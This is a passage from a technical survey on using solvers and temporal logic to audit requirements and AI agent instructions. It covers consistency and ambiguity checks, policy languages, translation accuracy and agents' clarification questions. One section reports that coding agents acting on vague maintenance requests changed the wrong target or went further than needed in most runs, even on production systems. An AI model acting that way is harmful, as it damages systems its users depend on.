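*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system that automates much of this procedure, and tests it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. The vocabulary had 85 variables, such as whether an alarm is active and how much fluid the machine has infused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 requirements in one batch, and the Z3 solver accepted the result on the first attempt.

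Of the 64 requirements, 39 have the form "if p, then q". Let B stand for the background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, and let R₁ to Rₙ stand for the translated requirements, where Rᵢ is pᵢ → qᵢ. VERIMED then runs four audits:

| Audit | Query | What "unsatisfiable" means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | B ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ | No situation satisfies all the requirements |
| Vacuousness | B ∧ pᵢ | Requirement i never applies |
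| Violatability | B ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The background facts alone make it impossible to break requirement i |
| Redundancy | B ∧ (all the requirements except Rᵢ) ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The other requirements already enforce requirement i |

For a requirement with no condition, ¬Rᵢ takes the place of pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ, and the vacuousness audit does not apply.

The 64 dialysis requirements were consistent, each could be violated, and none of the 39 conditional ones was vacuous. The redundancy audit flagged two. The first requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit, but another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so the alarm condition never arises in the formal model. The second specifies what the machine does when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range, but a separate requirement keeps it within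 that range.

Deleting either requirement as redundant would be dangerous, because safety responses are needed when something does go out of range. The solver assumes that the machine meets all the other requirements, including those that a faulty machine would break. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a requirement, not as sufficient grounds for deleting it. Instructions for agents can produce the same false alarm. Given rule 2, the solver would label the instruction "if you ever move a client's message without approval, tell me at once" as redundant, because rule 2 rules out the only case the instruction covers.

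The mailbox owner's rules would pass all four audits even though they conflict. They are consistent in the weak sense that some message satisfies them all, each rule can apply, each can be broken, and none follows from the others. Finding the conflict requires the stronger query, which covers every combination of facts.

### Planted faults and round trips

Hall and Eiers tested VERIMED's sensitivity to errors by altering requirements to make 256 faulty versions. The alterations imitated failures in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, such as alarms that no longer trigger and values outside their limits. VERIMED detected 249 of them (97.3%) by comparing each altered formula with the correct one and using the solver to find a situation in which the two differ. A person writing new instructions has no correct version to compare them with, so the detection rate does not measure how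 many faults the four audits would find in a new text.

In a separate experiment, Hall and Eiers replaced each of the 64 requirements, one at a time, with a faulty version. All 64 altered sets remained consistent, so the consistency audit found none of the faults. Comparison with the originals found 63. One of the faults reversed a rule that made the machine disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. The comparison missed one fault because the 85 variables could not express the difference it made.

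Comparing formulas is still useful for maintaining instructions. When somebody edits a rule, a solver can find a concrete case that the old and new versions treat differently, and the rule's owner can decide whether they intended the difference.

VERIMED tests for ambiguity by translating each requirement several times. It also checks the translation with a *round trip*, in which a model translates the formulas into English and back, and a solver compares the new formulas with the old. All 64 pairs were equivalent. On 144 requirements for a pump that delivers pain relief, 135 pairs were equivalent at once and the other nine after one repair.

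A round trip through the same model tests only whether its translations in the two directions agree, so it cannot show that the original translation was right. Suppose the model turns the owner's rule 2 into (delete ∧ client) → approved. It may then accurately describe this formula as "never delete a client's message without approval", and translating that sentence gives the same formula again. The round trip succeeds, although the formula wrongly lets the agent archive clients' messages without approval. The owner could catch this error by reading the reconstructed sentence, but the solver could not.

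Once the formulas exist, a solver can also check a proposed answer about a particular case, by testing whether the rules and the facts of the case entail it. If they don't, the solver gives a counterexample, a situation that fits the rules but not the answer. Hall and Eiers had a model answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given state, with up to five further attempts after a rejection. The feedback made a large difference to the final accuracy:

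| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

Seeing a concrete case would probably also help an owner who has to repair a set of rules. However, accuracy here means agreement with the formulas, so a mistranslated requirement would make a wrong answer count as correct.

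### Rules about order and time

The formulas so far describe a single moment. "Do not delete until I confirm" concerns the order of events, and VERIMED can only approximate such rules by describing the current state. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes whole sequences of moments. Its main additions are:

- X p: p is true at the next moment.
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment ("eventually").
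- G p: p is true now and at every later moment ("always").
- p U q: q is true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that ("until").

The obvious translation of the owner's instruction, ¬delete U confirm, is slightly wrong because it requires the owner to confirm at some point. If the owner never replies, the formula is false even though the agent has deleted nothing. The weaker operator W removes this requirement, so ¬delete W confirm is also true if the agent never deletes anything. Both formulas let the agent delete any number of files after a single confirmation. If the owner wants to confirm each deletion, the vocabulary has to connect each confirmation to a particular file.

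Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give a small example of a contradiction over time. Its three sentences state that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted, and that some request will be made:

G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬granted) ∧ F request

The last part plays the same role as the old client message. Without it, the other two parts hold in a world where nobody requests anything. The system found the contradiction by using small open models to translate and a solver to check the result.

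They then reworded the second sentence in five ways. The system translated "no request shall be granted" as G(¬request), which means that nobody ever makes a request. The solver still reported a contradiction, but for the wrong reason. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system joined the three formulas with "or" instead of "and", which made the combined formula satisfiable and hid the conflict. A change of wording that a person would hardly notice can change the solver's result.

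### Satisfiable rules that an agent cannot guarantee

An LTL formula is *satisfiable* if at least one sequence of events makes it true. The agent chooses only some of those events, while the owner, the clients and the mail server determine the rest. Rules are *realizable* together if the agent has a strategy that satisfies them all whatever the others do.

Suppose the owner wants the agent to archive old client messages eventually, but to archive nothing until the owner approves:

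G(old_client → F archive) ∧ (¬archive W approve)

A solver will report that these rules are satisfiable, because it can pick a sequence in which the owner approves. But if the owner goes on holiday and never replies, the agent has to break one of the rules as soon as there is an old client message. Assuming that the owner eventually approves makes the rules realizable, since the agent can then wait, but the guarantee depends on the owner actually replying.

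Rules can also be unrealizable because they require foresight. One example is "mark a message as urgent today if, and only if, the client will write again tomorrow". This rule is satisfiable for every possible client, since the correct marks could always be listed in hindsight. But the agent cannot guarantee that it will follow the rule, because it has to mark each message before it knows whether the client will write the next day.

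The mailbox conflict is a one-step version of the same problem. The agent encounters an old client message, and no response satisfies all three rules. Some tools do test for realizability. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes one called FRET, which accepts requirements in restricted English and passes them to programs that can analyse realizability. Andresel and colleagues' system checks only satisfiability, so it could approve the holiday example.

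### How accurately models translate into temporal logic

The solver's answer is only as good as the formulas, and the measured accuracy of translation into temporal logic varies enormously. Researchers have tried several ways to improve it:

- In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained small models on commands for robots and blocked any output that broke the grammar of the logic.
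- Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, had a language model break aerospace requirements into nested parts, which fixed rules then assembled into a formula.
- Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, rewarded a model during training for formulas that passed a solver's checks.
- In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) generated several formulas for the same text and computed sequences of events on which they disagreed. A model then judged which of those sequences the text allowed, and the system revised the formulas accordingly.

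Newcomb and Ochoa gave six general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two worked examples and 15 requirements from real specification documents.

| Study | Test material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | Three sets of robot commands, all represented in training | Accuracy | 99.6% on average |
| English and colleagues | Whichever of the three sets was missing from training | Accuracy | 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2% |
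| Saha and colleagues | Six cleaned versions of four public benchmarks | Equivalence to a reference formula | 75.8% to 100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace requirements | Semantic accuracy | 88.4% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from specification documents | Human judgment of single attempts | 63% to 83%, depending on the model |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 common requirements | Equivalence to a reference formula | Up to 78.6% |
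| Andresel and colleagues | 36 requirements from a "hard" benchmark | Match with an expert's interpretation | 75%, or 50% without similar stored examples |
| Quansah and Bonnah | A held-out tenth of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields | Equivalence to a reference formula | 27.8% |

Much of the variation comes from the tests. One of the robot datasets contains 2,130 different sentences but only 39 formulas, so a model trained on it has few new formulas to produce. Saha and colleagues found that 76% of the test examples in one widely used benchmark also appeared in its training data.

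Real rules are also longer than benchmark instructions. Saha and colleagues compared a benchmark of robot instructions, which averaged 9 words, with sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273. They translated each text four times, using two models at two settings. All four formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the robot instructions and 25.0% of the driving-law sections. None of the tests in the table used instructions for AI agents, but a long system prompt is probably more like the driving law than the robot instructions.

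The driving laws had no reference formulas, so human reviewers looked at a short sequence of events prohibited by each law's translated formula and judged whether the law prohibits it too. For 89 of 106 laws, most reviewers agreed that it did. If the law allows the sequence, the formula prohibits something legal and is therefore not necessary in the sense defined earlier. This test cannot show that a formula is sufficient, because a formula that passes may still permit illegal driving.

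More capable models have appeared since these tests and would probably do better. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly when given no examples. GPT 5.2, the best of the models Newcomb and Ochoa tested, was right in 83% of single attempts on a different set.

#### Errors that the solver does not notice

A consistency check catches few mistranslations. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, a program rejected formulas that had invalid syntax, that no sequence of events satisfies, or that every sequence satisfies. These checks caught 28.4% of the wrong translations, and only about a third of the formulas that passed them all were right. In 41 of the 100 uncaught errors they examined, the model had grouped the parts of the formula wrongly, and in 28 it had confused operators such as U and W.

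In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, models had particular trouble with permissions that have exceptions. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Models often wrote a formula that permits the override if neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it if either does, so a system that wrongly permits the override still satisfies the formula. Only 17% of single attempts were correct. Models also did badly (27% correct) on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They tended to leave out one half of the rule.

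Instructions for agents often give a general permission with an exception. For example, "You may archive anything except clients' messages" could be translated as "if the message is not from a client, the agent may archive it". This formula doesn't forbid archiving clients' messages, but a solver would still find it consistent.

The reference formulas are debatable as well. In one of Ma and colleagues' requirements, a navigation system must average the readings of two modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. They fault GPT-4o for treating "unless" as a simple negation, and their own formula uses U ("until") instead. But under the usual definition of U, their formula also requires one of those two events to happen eventually, which the English sentence does not. An accuracy score therefore measures agreement with one expert's interpretation.

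### Agent policies written as code

Several systems translate rules for agents into a policy language, which a program can analyse before the agent starts work. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use Datalog, a language of if-then rules. In their notation, the mailbox owner's rule 2 might become:

`Deny(a) :- MovesMessage(a), FromClient(a), not HasApproval(a).`

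This rule denies any action *a* that moves a client's message without approval. The FORGE system can produce such rules from natural language, but its guarantees hold only if the policy matches what the user intended.

Policy languages can hide conflicts between rules. In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, as it does in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in a software system. If one rule permits the agent to archive a message and another forbids it, the agent leaves the message alone and nobody learns that the rules conflict. Obligations are also hard to enforce this way, because an agent that does nothing never triggers a denial, even though the owner's rule 1 requires it to archive old messages.

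AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues' system, handles some of this by working out what the policy must achieve before a model writes the policy. It derives *floors* and *ceilings* from the text. Floors are sets of requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings limit what it may allow. A reviewer, who can be a person or a model, approves the small pieces that make up these floors and ceilings. A solver checks that each condition allows some requests but not all, and that the conditions attached to a permission can all hold at once. If they can't, the system removes conditions one at a time until it has a minimal contradictory set, which it can send back to the model for revision.

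This check finds permissions that nobody could ever use. It would probably not flag the mailbox rules, because the permission to archive old messages still covers newsletters. The owner would have to state that the agent must be able to archive old client messages too.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases for which they had a correct policy. It produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19, a valid proof showed that the policy met all its floors and ceilings, but the reviewer had approved at least one floor or ceiling that was wrong.

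When AutoCedar had to build its own vocabulary, it also failed on some requests because the vocabulary couldn't express them. Of 316 access requests based on three sets of real requirements, its vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly.

Other systems look for general faults in translated policies without building a separate target for each requirement. Vatsa and colleagues describe two that produce Cedar policies, Amazon's AgentCore Policy and a system by Mondl, Maisel and Brock that starts from agent instructions. The systems' checks include looking for conflicts and for rules that never apply. These checks require less work from the owner, but a policy can pass them and still permit the wrong things.

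### Instructions that resist translation

Some instructions have no good formula. "Be brief" does not specify a maximum length. A translator can replace it with "use at most 150 words", which a program can check, but the owner never chose that limit and might prefer 200 words when a contract is at stake.

Alternatively, the translator can introduce a true-or-false variable called *brief* and have a language model decide its value in each case. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses this approach to check contracts against a company's policies. Each formal rule combines simple statements, such as that a contract requires written confirmation of anything disclosed orally. A model judges whether each statement is true, and Z3 applies the rule to the answers. PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of 475 decisions, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged compliance directly. Calling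 every contract clause compliant would have scored 86.5%, so the F1 score for finding violations is more informative. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7%, compared with 42.2% for the model's direct judgments.

PolicyGuard's decisions were also stable, with 97% identical in all ten repeated runs. But a model can misunderstand a vague term the same way every time, and the solver will then apply the rule to the model's wrong answer. The solver also has no built-in meaning for *brief*, so it will treat "be brief" and "explain every decision in full detail" as compatible unless someone adds a background fact that connects them.

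"Use your judgment" is harder still, because the owner is leaving a decision to the agent. A formula that permits every choice is necessary but forbids nothing, while one that settles the choice in advance removes the discretion the owner wanted to give. Preferences such as "try not to disturb me" are difficult for a different reason, because an agent can follow them partly, whereas a formula is either true or false.

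Translation can weaken a loose timing requirement. One Virginia driving law requires an action as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit, and Saha and colleagues' system translated this as F, which means "eventually". A driver who delayed as long as possible would satisfy the formula. In standard LTL, where sequences never end, nobody could tell from a finite log that a driver had broken an "eventually" rule, because the action might still come later. Saha and colleagues use a variant for finite sequences, in which the action has to happen before the sequence ends, but it still doesn't have to happen quickly.

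In a long system prompt, the rules worth translating are those about which actions the agent may take, on what, and in which order. Matters such as tone and discretion are better left to a judge or a person. The solver then checks only the translated rules. If the owner also writes "use your judgment about anything urgent", the agent may take that as permission to move a client's message without approval, and the solver will not detect the conflict.

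## Detecting instructions that have more than one reading

A solver works on whichever reading the translator chose. If the person meant another one, the formulas can pass every audit and still describe the wrong instruction. An instruction is *ambiguous* if it has two or more plausible readings that differ in what they permit. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Two programs could both satisfy this request but return different results for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while the other removes every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4.

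### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

A vague instruction has no exact boundary. "Archive old messages" clearly covers a message from five years ago and not one from this morning, but it's unclear whether it covers one from three weeks ago. Listing the readings would be pointless, because any cut-off between a week and a year would count as one. An instruction can also lack a fact that the agent needs. The agent can't follow "Forward the contract to my accountant" without knowing who the accountant is, even though the instruction is neither ambiguous nor vague. The owner has to choose a reading if the instruction is ambiguous, set a limit or trust the agent's judgment if it's vague, and supply the fact if one is missing.

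Researchers classify unclear instructions differently. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish ambiguity, where each reading leads to a complete answer, from underspecification, where the agent cannot succeed without a missing detail, and they test only underspecification. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had annotators plant 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks, with 42% classed as missing information, 36% as ambiguities and 22% as contradictions. The benchmark counts a request for the number of "quick pit stops" as missing information because it gives no time limit, although "quick" is a textbook example of a vague word. Results for "ambiguous" instructions in one benchmark may therefore cover instructions that another benchmark labels differently.

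### Two readings of "do not delete until I confirm"

Suppose the mailbox owner adds the instruction "do not delete until I confirm". The simple translation with W, the weak "until", lets a single confirmation unlock all later deletions, but the owner may want to confirm each message separately. The two readings are:

- **Reading A:** ¬delete W confirm
- **Reading B:** for every message m, ¬delete(m) W confirm(m)

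In reading A, *delete* and *confirm* refer to any message. This sequence separates the two readings:

1. The owner confirms message 1.
2. The agent deletes message 1.
3. The agent deletes message 2.

Under reading A, the agent may delete messages once the owner has confirmed any message. Under reading B, it may delete a message only after the owner has confirmed that message. A solver can detect the ambiguity by finding a sequence of events that satisfies A but not B. B entails A, because under B the first deletion always follows a confirmation, so no sequence satisfies B but not A. A program that searched only for that second kind of sequence would miss the ambiguity.

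The choice of vocabulary can also hide an ambiguity. If the formulas describe a single moment with the variables *delete* and *confirmed*, both readings become delete → confirmed. The translations would then all match, however many there were, because the vocabulary cannot express the difference between the readings.

### Sampling several translations

VERIMED, Hall and Eiers' system for auditing requirements, uses variation between translations as a sign of ambiguity. If a sentence has several plausible readings, a language model that translates it repeatedly may not choose the same one every time. The test works as follows:

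1. The model translates the requirement five times, independently and at a setting that makes its output more varied.
2. For each pair of formulas P and Q, the solver checks whether P ∧ ¬Q can be true, given the background facts, and whether Q ∧ ¬P can. If neither can, the formulas are equivalent.
3. If any two formulas differ, VERIMED flags the requirement, and the solver supplies a witness.
4. The model uses this evidence to rewrite the requirement, and the test starts again on the new wording.
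5. Once all the translations agree, the user receives the rewritten requirement to review.

Hall and Eiers give the example of a rule that keeps the temperature of dialysis fluid between 33°C and 40°C. One translation excludes both endpoints, another includes both, and a third excludes 33°C but includes 40°C. A temperature of exactly 33°C is a witness that separates the second translation from the other two, because only the second allows it.

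VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements, and the translations of all 12 agreed after the model rewrote them. In some cases, the model achieved this by changing what was required. One requirement had a pump deliver an anti-coagulant "at the set rate or set volume", and the model changed this to "at exactly the set rate", which removed the volume option. Another required that the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" in a certain state. The model changed this so that the pump cannot be "started or kept running", which also prohibits leaving it on.

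In a third case, two rules set different air-detection limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. The rewrite assigns 200 to the lower range, which is cautious because that range has the stricter limit, but the original wording supports either reading equally.

The engineers may have meant all of these things, but the translations would probably have converged just as well if the model had written "at exactly the set volume". Convergence shows that the new sentence is clear to this model, and any clear sentence passes, even one that says the opposite of what the person meant. If the mailbox owner wants to confirm each deletion, "after my first confirmation you may delete anything" would pass the test even though it contradicts what they want.

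The final review is supposed to catch this, but an owner who reads a clear, sensible sentence may not realize that it settles a question they never considered. Showing them the witness first and letting them choose would be safer.

The test's error rates are unknown because nobody independently labelled which of the 64 requirements were ambiguous. The test may have flagged some clear requirements because the model translated them carelessly. The published counts of different formulas are also hard to interpret, since one requirement has 14 even though the model reportedly translated it five times.

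Five translations can miss a less common reading. If the model produces that reading 10% of the time, all five translations agree with a probability of 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. Twenty translations would reduce this to about 12%. More samples from the same model don't help if it never produces the reading the owner had in mind.

### Ordering the readings by strength

The owner doesn't always have to choose between readings before the agent starts work. An agent that gets a confirmation for each message satisfies both readings of the deletion rule, though it causes more interruptions. Acar and Goldweber use this kind of relationship in their *entailment graphs*.

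A language model first writes a pool of candidate formulas for an instruction, ten in the experiments. A solver groups the equivalent formulas and draws an arrow from each formula to every weaker one it entails. Two searches then follow the arrows, using background information about the situation, called the context.

The downward search looks for the weakest formulas that are still sufficient, meaning that they permit only what the instruction permits. Suppose it has accepted a formula u and is considering a weaker formula v. Anything that satisfies u is already acceptable, so the language model only has to judge whether the extra cases that v permits, those satisfying v ∧ ¬u, all comply with the instruction. For the deletion rule, u is reading B, v is reading A, and the extra cases include the sequence in which the agent deletes message 2 without confirmation. If the model finds a case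 that breaks the instruction, the search keeps B.

The upward search looks for the strongest necessary formulas, meaning those the instruction guarantees. It starts with the weakest formulas and checks at each edge whether the instruction also guarantees v → u, which is what the stronger formula u adds to the weaker formula v.

Let N be the conjunction ("and") of the formulas that the upward search returns, and S the disjunction ("or") of those that the downward search returns. What the two searches leave undecided, given the context, is

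N ∧ ¬S ∧ context.

If no situation satisfies this formula, the context has settled the meaning. Otherwise, the formula describes the cases that the person still needs to decide.

#### The payment example

Acar and Goldweber work through the instruction "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", with four candidates:

| Candidate | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| Token | Mutual TLS (both sides present certificates) and a signed token that authorizes payments |
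| Allowlist | Mutual TLS and an approved network address |
| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credentials | Valid credentials of any kind |

Token and Allowlist each entail TLS, and TLS entails Credentials. Neither Token nor Allowlist entails the other.

In the first context, the service handles card payments on an open network, where no list of addresses covers all legitimate customers. An industry standard also requires proof that each request is authorized for payments. The solver rules out Allowlist because it contradicts the facts about the network. The downward search accepts Token and tests whether Token can be weakened to TLS. The language model rejects this change because requests without a token would lack the required proof, so the search stops at Token. The upward search moves from Credentials to TLS and then to Token, since the standard requires each addition. Both searches return Token,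 so nothing remains undecided.

The only fact in the second context is that the service must have at least two independent layers of authentication. Token and Allowlist are each sufficient, and neither can be weakened to TLS, because TLS is a single layer. The upward search reaches TLS but goes no further, because the instruction doesn't guarantee a token or an allowlist. The undecided formula covers systems where every request uses mutual TLS, but at least one request has no token and at least one comes from an unlisted address. The question for the owner is whether the second layer must be a token or an allowlist, or could be another independent mechanism.

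#### Results and what the proof assumes

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 security and deployment rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so no selection was needed. An expert judged the selections for the other 20, partly by deploying configurations that followed or broke each rule. Acar and Goldweber compared the method with three alternatives. In majority voting, the selection comes from the largest group of equivalent formulas. In "universal self-consistency", a model is shown all the candidates and picks the most consistent one. The third alternative used the same language model without the graph, so the model judged each candidate as a whole.

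| Method | Matched the expert's reference | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority voting was unsafe in 25% of cases and self-consistency in 10%. That 10% is only two cases, so the graph's safety advantage over self-consistency could be due to chance. The comparison without the graph suggests that a model judges the difference between two formulas more reliably than it judges a whole formula against a sentence.

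A vote among translations can select an unsafe reading. In one example, a rule required all methods of a web interface to have logging enabled. The largest group, four of the ten translations, accepted an interface with no methods, while a group of three required at least one method. Amazon treats an interface with no logging configured as a violation, so the largest group's reading was unsafe. The graph selected the stricter formula, and its undecided formula reduced to the disputed case, an interface with no methods.

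The proof of safety assumes that the language model never accepts a false entailment. Wrongly rejecting true ones, however many, only makes the selected formula stricter than necessary, and a poor pool of candidates doesn't make the result unsafe either. The assumption is still demanding, and it failed at least once in the 20 cases. The model accepted 30 entailments, and a solver could check 23 of them using the expert's formulas. Of those, 22 were correct, and the one mistake did not affect a final selection.

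Wrong acceptances caused the three unsafe selections among the 152 further statements. Two involved the same rule, which required an encryption setting to be "ENABLED". The model treated capitalization as unimportant and accepted a formula that also allowed "enabled", which does not turn encryption on. In the third, a rule about code included the remark "(Node.js and Python only)". The model treated the rule as not applying to other languages and accepted a formula that allowed Java code that Amazon's service would not run.

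Ten more selections were too weak for a different reason. The proof's procedure checks that the strongest candidates are sufficient before starting from them, but the program Acar and Goldweber tested skipped this check. In ten pools no candidate was sufficient, and the program returned one anyway instead of reporting that it had found nothing. Counting these failures, at most 139 of the 152 selections (91.4%) were safe.

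### When agents ask for clarification

Checking the text before work begins cannot reveal every gap, so an agent also needs to notice gaps as it works. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with planted gaps and a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The model resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Resolving contradictions depended least on exploration, since the conflicting statements were often in the description itself.

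Huang and colleagues measured how often agents ask questions. They made versions of their 48 tasks without the restrictions, and others in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents that asked a question received no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers replaced the outcomes of those runs with the same agent's average on the fully specified task. The success rate with full instructions was 76.5%, counting only runs that both finished the task and obeyed the constraints.

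| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked least often about constraints, probably because an agent can finish a task without knowing what it was supposed to avoid. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents finished 72.3% of runs but complied with them in only 46.6%. This is a problem for side constraints such as "do not delete until I confirm", because the agent is unlikely to notice that it needs to ask.

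A missing goal prompted more than twice as many questions as an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed details from tasks. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

Wrong assumptions can do serious damage when an agent controls live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. The agents did not need approval for each command. Depending on the agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Unclear references such as "the old one" were the main cause of changes to the wrong target. The agents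 were barely less likely to act when the wording placed the work on a shared or production system, where mistakes are harder to undo.

### Whether asking helps

Asking the user questions helps when the agent asks about the right things. Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On tasks that involved choosing and using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the original versions. With details removed, it solved 47% without asking questions and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and gained 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount but asked in only 73% of trials, so some of GPT-5.2's questions were probably unnecessary. On coding tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

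The results are much worse when a task contains several gaps that appear as the work proceeds. Trinh and colleagues put three to five in each task and made every one of them essential:

| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: able to ask | Coding tasks: full information | Coding tasks: able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
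| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

An agent that resolves three of four gaps still fails, which explains part of the drop. Asking about everything isn't a good solution either. About 46% of Opus 4.6's questions on the database tasks, and 74% on the coding tasks, didn't address any of the planted gaps. Newer models may do better, and training can help. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions improved both its questions and its pass rate. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests a wider range of interactions, including requests for approval and reports that a task is impossible. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks.

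How readily an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. In 300 trials, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they told it that the user was very busy. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The mailbox owner's third rule, "finish without asking anything", goes further by forbidding questions, which are the agent's best way to find out what the deletion rule means.

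How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the software around the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents using NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, while agents using the other three programs asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

The owner's time is limited, especially if several agents need it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search existing records for a missing requirement, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask a person they share. Having more independent work can lead an agent to ask sooner, presumably because it has something useful to do while it waits. If every agent does this, the person has more questions to answer.

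### Asking about a case where the readings differ

*Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a useful question must be about something that affects the task, and the user must be able to answer it. Few mailbox owners could say which of two temporal formulas they meant, but most could answer a question about the witness, such as "If you confirm message 1, may I delete message 2 as well?" Each question should also cover only one thing. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several into one.

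Lahiri describes TiCoder, which applies this approach to programming. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

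The answer can only distinguish between readings that somebody has thought of. If the agent showed the owner a list of messages before asking for confirmation, the owner might have meant to approve deleting only the messages on that list, and none that arrived later. Whether the agent may delete message 2 would then depend on whether it was on the list, but the question about messages 1 and 2 doesn't mention a list.

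## Checking that a formal version says what the instruction said

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A verifier, which proves that code meets its specification, will accept the program. The proof is correct, but the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck* to show what a proof leaves unchecked.

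The same thing can happen to the mailbox owner's first rule, "archive every message older than 30 days". The right formula is old → move. If the translator reverses the arrow and writes move → old, the formula forbids archiving newer messages but doesn't require the agent to archive old ones, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

Such faults are common even in specifications that experts publish. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified programming whose makers reviewed their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated.

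Programs can catch some of these faults without comparing the formula with the instruction. AlphaVerus tests a specification by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies it, such as one that returns an empty list. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes checks that evaluate a mathematical statement on actual numbers and look for proofs that succeed only because the statement is vacuous. These checks caught mistakes that every model judge in the experiments had missed, but a formula that covers fewer cases than the original sentence can still pass them.

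A language model can be asked whether a formula matches an instruction, but models are not always good at this. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models judged whether each of 405 specifications contained an error. They agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 64% of cases and reported too many errors.

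### Describing the formula without seeing the instruction

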